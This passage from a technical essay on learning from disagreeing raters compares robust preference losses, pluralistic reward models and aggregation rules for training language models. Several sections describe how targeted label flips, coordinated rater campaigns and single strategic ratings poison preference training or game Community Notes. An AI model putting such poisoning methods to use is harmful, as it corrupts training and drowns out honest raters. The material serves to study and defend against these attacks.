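| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones, where it ended up nearly four times as far from the clean policy as plain DPO. At a flip rate of 30%, its formula adds 0.75 to the pull of every comparison. These extra pulls cancel on average when the flips are random, but an attacker can choose flips whose extra pulls all point the same way. Dr. DPO fails against targeted flips because it gives more weight to the comparisons that the model already fits, so once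 the model has begun to learn the attacker's labels, Dr. DPO treats the honest ones as outliers.

Trim-K, Yang and colleagues' own method, removes the K pairs on which a flipped label would do the most damage. In their model, an honest label pulls towards one reply with a force of 1 − σ(m), and a flipped label pulls towards the other with a force of σ(m). The two forces add up to 1 at every margin m, so the damage a flip can do depends only on β and on how much the two replies' features differ. The developer can calculate this before training. The method ignores the labels, so unlike margin-based filters, it removes dissenting and majority votes on any given pair at the same rate. It may still remove the most contested topics, if the replies to those differ most. With clean data and K set for a 30% attack, trimming made the result worse by 0.018. Against targeted flips, Trim-K did slightly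 worse than plain DPO because it removed only 42% of the flipped pairs.

A simple penalty for moving away from the reference model provided most of the protection against targeted label flips, and trimming added a little. This result overstates the penalty's benefit because Yang and colleagues had trained the reference model on the unflipped labels. In smaller tests without this advantage, trimming with a penalty still beat DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. At 5%, the defence moved the policy further from the clean one than the attack did.

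These policies had only 384 adjustable weights on top of a frozen text encoder, so the numbers may not hold for full language models. But the results are good evidence that protecting a model against random errors can make it more vulnerable to deliberate ones.

### A 5% campaign and a 5% minority

A limit tight enough to stop a campaign by 5% of raters also limits a sincere minority of 5%. If 95 people report 0 and five report 1, the median is 0 whether the five are paid or sincere. Asking them again helps separate slips from stable views, but it doesn't help here because paid raters can repeat their answers.

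*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured the harm to minorities in distributed learning, where many participants compute gradients from their own data and a server combines them. In one test, the participants held different handwritten digits, and some digits were much rarer than others. In a separate test with balanced data, a fifth of the participants were hostile and copied one honest participant. The table gives the trained model's accuracy. The columns come from different datasets, so only numbers within a column are comparable.

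| How the server combines gradients | Rare digits, no attackers | 20% copy one participant |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Median of each dimension | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Geometric median, after averaging random pairs | 97.3% | 91.2% |
| Average, with each participant's contribution clipped | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Even with no attackers, the medians learned only the two or three most common digits. Attackers who copied an honest participant made the results worse, and the server can't filter out the copies because they are identical to honest contributions. The plain average did best in both columns, but it has no protection against participants who send extreme values. Clipping, which limits each participant's influence much as Huber's loss does, kept nearly all of the accuracy. This is encouraging for per-person limits, if they are loose enough.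 However, digits have correct labels, so learning the rare ones took nothing away from the common ones.

### The least error any rule can guarantee

When honest raters disagree, no method can avoid error altogether. Suppose 100 raters each report a number. Five report 1, ninety report 0 and five report −1, and the developer knows that up to five may be hostile. The honest average is −0.053 if the hostile raters are the five who reported 1, and 0.053 if they are the five who reported −1. The developer sees the same reports in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.053 in one of them.

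Karimireddy and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a share δ of participants is hostile, and the honest participants' gradients vary around their average with a variance of up to ζ². For smooth losses that curve upwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere, every method has a worst case in which its loss exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times

δζ²/μ

More training doesn't reduce this. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) similarly derives a lower bound from two problems that a method can't tell apart.

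The variance limit is unrealistic for many models, because participants' gradients may differ more when the model is far from its best fit. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the variance be as large as G² + B² × (size of the average honest gradient)². With f hostile participants out of n, they prove that a guarantee is possible only if f/n is below 1/(2 + B²), and that the excess loss is then at least

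(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

in the worst case. If B is 0, hostile participants must be fewer than half, as in classical robust statistics. If B² is 8, they must be fewer than a tenth. The bound also rises faster than the hostile share. With B at 0, going from 5% to 20% hostile participants raises it sixfold.

For raters, G measures how strongly honest people still want to change the model in different directions when it is at its best overall compromise. If one model can satisfy everybody, G is zero and the lower bound disappears. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that very large models often come close to this, because they can fit every participant's data at once. This works when participants have data on different digits, but no increase in size lets a single shared score satisfy raters who want opposite replies to the same prompt, as in the café question.

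### Imitating a small group

Giving small groups extra weight creates the opposite risk. Under worst-group training, a group of 1% can have as much influence as everyone else combined, so a campaign that passes for such a group gains a great deal of influence. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, found this effect in classifiers required to have equal error rates across two groups. Poisoned data reduced their accuracy more than it did for unconstrained classifiers, and the stricter the requirement, the larger the drop. Poisoning the smallest group did the most damage. The attack worked even when the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled examples to add.

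Systems that reward agreement between opposing camps have a similar weakness. Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, places each rater on a scale of viewpoints. In effect, it fits a line to a note's ratings along that scale and scores the note by the line's height at the neutral point. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes how a single rating can exploit this. If a note's supporters all sit moderately to one side, an attacker can raise its score by rating it low from an account further out on the same side, which makes the line steeper. Larger groups can suppress notes selectively. In the simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), when about 20% of raters coordinated against notes with one political leaning, they blocked all of the targeted notes that deserved publication without affecting notes they hadn't targeted.

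*Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) offers a partial defense against corrupted data. Its method guarantees that a group's average prediction changes by no more than the amount of corruption in that group's own data, plus a small error. Standard training doesn't guarantee this. For example, if half of all labels are 0 and half are 1, and the model has to predict the same value for everyone, a few flipped labels can change every prediction. The method can be applied to an existing model after training, and on census data it blocked simple attacks without reducing accuracy.

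The groups in this guarantee are groups of examples, so a developer would have to define them by something like topic or the rater's background. A campaign whose raters posed as members of a small religion could then do little to the model's replies on other subjects. It could still distort replies about that religion, where its votes would be mixed with real members' votes.

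## Ways to keep several views in training

One score per reply can't suit both the 70 café raters who want bluntness and the 30 who want caution, even after a developer has removed every mistaken or fake vote. Several designs estimate more than a single score, and they differ a good deal in the data they need.

| Design | What training estimates | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | a range of values for each reply | ordinary comparisons |
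| Mixture of groups | a few reward models and their weights | comparisons, preferably several votes per pair |
| Model for each rater | one reward function per person | rater identifiers and many answers from each |
| Proportional policy | how often to give each reply | comparisons among all the replies to a prompt |

### A range of values for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a distribution of values for each reply. In the simpler version it predicts a mean μ and a spread s. The loss for a rater who chose reply a over reply b is

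−log Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²))

This is the probit loss with the margin divided by the combined spread. The statistic r² gives the share of the variation in value that comes from differences between replies. The rest comes from something the data don't record, such as who the rater was.

One test used Anthropic's HH data, where raters judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model had an r² of 0.89 when trained only on the helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 when trained only on the harmlessness ones. When it was trained on both, r² fell to 0.53, even though no label marked which standard a rater had used.

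The researchers then scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, which penalises replies that rate well by one standard and badly by the other. On prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply 25% of the time. A version that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible scores preferred it 13% of the time when replies were scored by the 1st percentile, but lost two points of accuracy on helpfulness. Without percentile scoring, this version preferred the harmful reply 32% of the time, more often than the ordinary model, so the benefit depended on using the low end of the distribution.

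Votes alone still don't determine how large the spread is. The loss also treats the values of the two replies as independent, so the model doesn't capture that the people who like the blunt reply are the ones who dislike the cautious one. It can show that the café question is contested, but it can't predict which reply will suit which people.

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, use disagreement when the model answers, without retraining it. The model drafts several replies, and the method picks the one with the highest

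−(1/t) × log(average of exp(−t × rating))

This is a tilted average of people's ratings, and a larger t gives more weight to the lowest ones. Suppose seven raters give the blunt reply a 9 and three give it a 2, while all ten give a 6 to a third reply that names the risks and suggests a trial run. The blunt reply has the higher mean, 6.9, and still wins at t = 0.1 with a value of 6.3. At t = 1 its value drops to 3.2, and the third reply wins with a 6.

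Human raters gave the drafts with the highest average score a mean rating of 7.56, and gave those chosen by the best variant of DARC 8.08. The gain was 0.13 points on the 20% of prompts where raters disagreed least about the original choice, and 1.04 points on the 20% where they disagreed most. A rule that only gave up quality to gain agreement would have lowered the mean, so some of the gain probably came from avoiding replies whose scores were too high by luck.

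When human ratings aren't available, Zou and colleagues reword each reply and see how much a reward model's score changes. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, which fell to 0.41 after they controlled for average score and length. That is good enough to find contested prompts, but not to measure how contested they are. DARC also gives every user the same reply, so it helps the 30 only if one of the drafts is a compromise they can accept.

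### A mixture of groups

A mixture model assumes that the votes come from K groups, each with its own reward function. *MiCRo* (2025) gives the probability of a recorded choice as

w₁(x)σ(m₁) + … + w_K(x)σ(m_K)

where m₁ is the margin under the first group's rewards, and the weights depend on the prompt x. On the café question, two groups with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and firm, opposite preferences reproduce the vote.

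A 70–30 vote split could come from two groups that always disagree, or from a single Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 0.85. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* points out that infinitely many mixtures fit the same vote shares. The fitted groups therefore depend on the assumption that a few reward functions explain many pairs, and they needn't match any real groups. Anonymous data can also hide which reply is best on average, as in the example from Gölz and colleagues and a similar construction in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025).

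*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* therefore sets a more modest goal. On every pair, the share of reward models that favour a reply should match the share of raters who do. For the café pair, ten reward models would meet this goal if seven of them favoured bluntness. This method needs several votes per pair but no rater identifiers. A small set of models is enough for the same reason that a small poll is. If k reward models copied k raters drawn at random, the expected squared error on a pair would be p(1 − p)/k, where p is the share of raters who favour a given reply. That is at most 1/(4k). In the experiments, the researchers trained up to eight models one after another, each on the error left by the earlier ones, and the gains tapered off at about six.

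The same paper proves that a developer can prune extreme reward models without losing much calibration. A model is extreme if its rate of disagreement with the population is more than β times the best single model's rate, plus a small allowance. Extreme models hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. The bound is reassuring when people mostly agree. But if the best single model contradicts a random rater 30% of the time, as on questions like the café one, no model can be extreme at β = 4, and at β = 3 pruning could remove up to half of the weight.

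A simpler method is available if the developer knows which group each rater belongs to. *PAFO* (2026) first trains a reward model on all raters' data, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and then continues training a copy on the minority's data.

Some evidence suggests that mixtures handle varied raters better than filters do. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports an experiment on simulated control tasks in which the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 while the number of comparisons stayed fixed. The mixture's score hardly changed, while that of a method that filters out wrong labels dropped notably. The researchers explain that the filter targets corrupted labels, which offers little protection when people really prefer different things.

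### A model for each rater

Fitting a separate reward model to every person would take far too much data, so most methods share the bulk of the model. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward functions for everyone and a set of weights for each rater:

reward for rater u = w_u1 × r₁ + … + w_uB × r_B

A new rater needs to give only enough answers to fit B weights. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on this method by separating what raters share from where they differ.

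*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) shows that choosing a reply after learning who is asking never does worse on average than choosing one reply for everybody. In the café case, a single reply suits at most 70% of people, while replies matched to each person's preference could suit them all.

The people who most need a personal model may get only part of the benefit. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) includes a simulated user whose choices matched the majority label only a third of the time. A pooled reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but a model trained on that user alone succeeded. A personalised model that shared most of its parameters across users succeeded only in part.

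The main difficulty is getting enough data from each person. That study tests new users with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons each, and *CoPL* (2025) uses only 8 or 16. *PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for scarce data by guessing labels for replies the user never compared. This may help typical users most, since guesses about unusual users may be wrong more often, and the wrong guesses become training data about them.

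### Shares in proportion to support

A developer who can't tell users apart can still give each view some of the replies. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for a policy that gives each reply with a probability close to the share of people who rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal that share, but they do limit it. If 60% of people prefer some other reply to this one, at most 40% can rank this one first. The method finds the tightest such limit uᵢ for each reply and sets

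probability of reply i = uᵢ / (sum of all the limits)

If raters split 70/30 between two replies, the policy produces those replies with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. For the five raters who ranked the blunt reply, the cautious reply and the refusal, the policy's probabilities approach 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which are the shares of raters who ranked each one first.

It isn't always exact. Suppose half the raters rank three replies in the order blunt, compromise, cautious, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50/50 and every limit is 0.5, so the compromise gets a third of the replies although nobody ranks it first. Kim and colleagues prove that with M replies, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

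They also limit what a group can gain by misreporting. A group that makes up a share w of the people can't raise the probability of its favourite reply above (1 + w)/2. This is weak protection against a campaign by 5% of the people, which might reach 52.5%. With only two replies, though, the campaign gets exactly 5%.

Proportional policies please fewer people on average. If users split 70/30 as the raters did and the model can't tell who is asking, a 70/30 policy gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them the reply they prefer, while a policy that always gives the blunt reply satisfies 70%. The researchers measured the same tradeoff using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Their proportional policy won 60% of comparisons against a randomly chosen film and standard RLHF won 78%, but RLHF never recommended some of the films that people ranked first. Under the proportional policy, the worst-served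 group still got about half its share.

The results for language models are much less convincing. The next table compares the proportional method with DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show how much of its due share the worst-served group received.

| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Worst group, proportional | Worst group, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite colours | 62% | 86% | 9% | 0% |
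| Expertise of replies | 76% | 77% | 14% | 13% |
| Style of replies | 84% | 85% | 50% | 38% |

On the favourite-colours task, the worst-served group received less than a tenth of its share, even though the objective was proportionality. The problems on the other two tasks are partly due to measurement, because GPT-4.1 had to classify each reply by the group it suited.

### Merging votes and keeping them

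Two studies from the AAAI conference in 2026 tested what a developer should do with several people's judgments of the same reply. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FGD-Align*, turn each judgment into a range, so that "A is clearly better" becomes 0.8 to 1.0 and a tie becomes 0.4 to 0.6. They combine the raters' ranges into a label μ between 0 and 1 and train on

μ × f(m) + (1 − μ) × f(−m)

where f is DPO's loss and m is the margin of reply A over reply B. The best fit is μ, so much depends on how they compute it.

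The method first finds a consensus with Tukey's biweight, using a cutoff based on the typical disagreement among raters. If more than half of the raters give identical answers, the typical disagreement is zero, so every dissenter falls outside the cutoff. The method then ranks raters by their distance from the consensus and gives the most distant ones little weight. With the paper's settings, the three dissenters among ten café raters keep 11% of the weight instead of 30%. If everyone answered "clearly better" for one side or the other, the plain average would be 0.66, but the method's label is 0.81. The method also gives less weight to criteria on which raters disagree. These steps make sense if dissent is mostly error, but they are an odd way to pursue one of the paper's aims, protecting minorities.

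On pairs from MultiPref where raters agreed, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way picked the preferred reply 90% of the time, against 80% for DPO. It also better distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.81 against 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. For contested pairs, Pan and colleagues use a measure that gives higher scores to predictions nearer 50%, so on a 70/30 pair a prediction of 50% scores the maximum of 1, while the correct prediction of 70% scores 0.8. The model scored 0.921 on this measure, compared with 0.920 before any preference training.

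The second study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), collected new ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. They scored replies to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each reply, and their ratings differed on 85% of replies. The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways.

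| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasise that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but it also gave the model about three times as many examples. Averaging is the fairer comparison because, like majority voting, it leaves one rating per reply, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. This suggests that majority voting discards useful information, perhaps because one strong objection can shift an average without changing the majority. The results don't show that the trained models represented minorities better, because GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs for toxicity, and a model can become less toxic without moving closer to any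 particular group's preferences.

### Robust within raters, proportional across them

FGD-Align applies its robust step across raters, where it can't separate slips from dissent. A better place for it is within each rater's own answers. Suppose 70 of the hundred café raters sincerely prefer bluntness, 30 sincerely prefer caution, and everyone slips 10% of the time. If each rater answers once, the record is 66/34. Now let each rater answer several times and train in two steps:

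1. Fit each rater's answers separately with the sigmoid loss, which settles on the reply that the rater chose most often.
2. Fit the model to these settled choices with logistic loss, counting each rater once.

The first step removes most slips because it compares raters only with themselves. The second keeps the 30, because logistic loss preserves the share.

| Answers per rater | Fitted share for bluntness, 10% slips | Fitted share for bluntness, 30% slips |
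|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 58% |
| 3 | 69% | 61% |
| 5 | 70% | 63% |
| 9 | 70% | 66% |

The order of the losses matters. With logistic loss in both steps, the result would be 66% no matter how often people answered, because each rater's slips would still count in that rater's share. With sigmoid loss in both steps, the views of the 30 would disappear from the result.

This design needs rater identifiers and repeated answers, and most datasets have little of either. In the study by Ali and colleagues, each person rated five replies, all to different prompts. A developer could instead pool a rater's answers to related questions and apply the robust loss to that rater's weights in a model like *LoRe*. But one person's preferences can vary by topic. If someone likes bluntness about money but wants gentleness about illness, and only one of their eight answers concerns illness, the robust loss may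 treat that answer as a mistake.

The first step also makes weak preferences look stronger. If all hundred raters choose bluntness seven times in ten, taking the majority of five answers from each would raise its share from 70% to 84%. The second step counts accounts, not people, so someone with fifty accounts still has fifty votes.

A developer who wants only the overall share needs to link answers to people only within a random sample of raters. Asking that sample the same questions twice gives an estimate of the slip rate. With a slip rate of 10%, the correction from robust DPO turns the recorded 66% into (0.66 − 0.1)/0.8 = 70%, although it doesn't reveal who holds which view.

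### One standard or several

The first argument for a single standard is accountability. If everyone gets the same model, outsiders can test it, and people can check that they are treated the same as others. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, takes this objection to personalized models seriously, along with the risks that they trap people in their current opinions or learn how to manipulate them. A merged model also needs no record of who prefers what, which is sensitive information because someone's taste in replies can reveal their politics or health.

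Gârbacea nevertheless argues that a merged model serves an average user who doesn't exist, and that personal models help people with minority preferences without making the majority worse off. This is persuasive for tone, length and technical level, where the reply mostly affects the person who reads it. Gârbacea would apply the same standards to everyone for factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to third parties. Value-laden and sensitive topics form a middle category, where personalisation would need safeguards. Many of the hardest disagreements fall into that category, so someone still has to decide how far to accommodate each view.

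Sometimes a developer should refuse to represent a view. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, a reward model trained only on helpfulness chose the harmful reply for 52% of the trick prompts, and one trained only on harmlessness chose it for 4%. Letting each model make half of the decisions would produce a harmful choice 28% of the time, slightly more often than training on the merged data did. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* accepts that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested or sensitive issues, but adds that neutral replies can carry a hidden slant and that refusing too often makes a model less useful. A developer could also use a refusal policy to drop an unwelcome view without admitting it, which is a reason to publish the list of topics the policy covers.

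Dividing people into groups can misrepresent them too. Ali and colleagues found that models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's, by 0.035. The gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was more than twice as large. Agreement within each gender, ethnic and political group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A model that gave every woman the average woman's preferences would be wrong about many women. Grouping people by their choices avoids this stereotype, but it requires keeping a record of those choices.

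### What a developer could measure and publish

Developers could report who loses influence under a robust loss without releasing any individual's answers. Suppose a developer replaces logistic loss with the flip likelihood, set for a 10% flip rate, and the trained model gives the blunt café reply a probability of 95%. The developer can easily calculate each rater's pull at that point.

| | Raters who chose blunt | Raters who chose cautious |
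|---|---|---|
| Pull under logistic loss | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Pull under the flip likelihood | 0.044 | 0.27 |
| Pull kept | 88% | 29% |

The same calculation over a whole dataset gives the average pull of each group of raters and the share of each group's labels that the loss down-weights. A label could be counted as down-weighted if it keeps less than half of its pull, for instance. Here the loss down-weights none of the blunt raters' labels and all of the cautious raters' labels. For a filter, the equivalent figure is the share of each group's labels that it deletes.

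The third figure is how well the model fits minority raters before and after robust training, measured by average logistic loss on held-out choices. In this example, the loss rises from 1.2 to 3.0 for the cautious raters and falls from 0.36 to 0.05 for the blunt raters. Accuracy would not show this change, because a model that gives the blunt reply a 70% probability and one that gives it 95% both pick the blunt reply every time.

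A developer can group raters by how often they disagree with the majority instead of by demographics, using half of each rater's answers to assign the groups and the other half to measure how well the model fits them. Figures for groups of only a few people should stay unpublished, because they could identify the raters. To interpret the remaining figures, the developer could ask a sample of the down-weighted raters the same questions again, which would help to distinguish views that training suppressed from mistakes that it removed.
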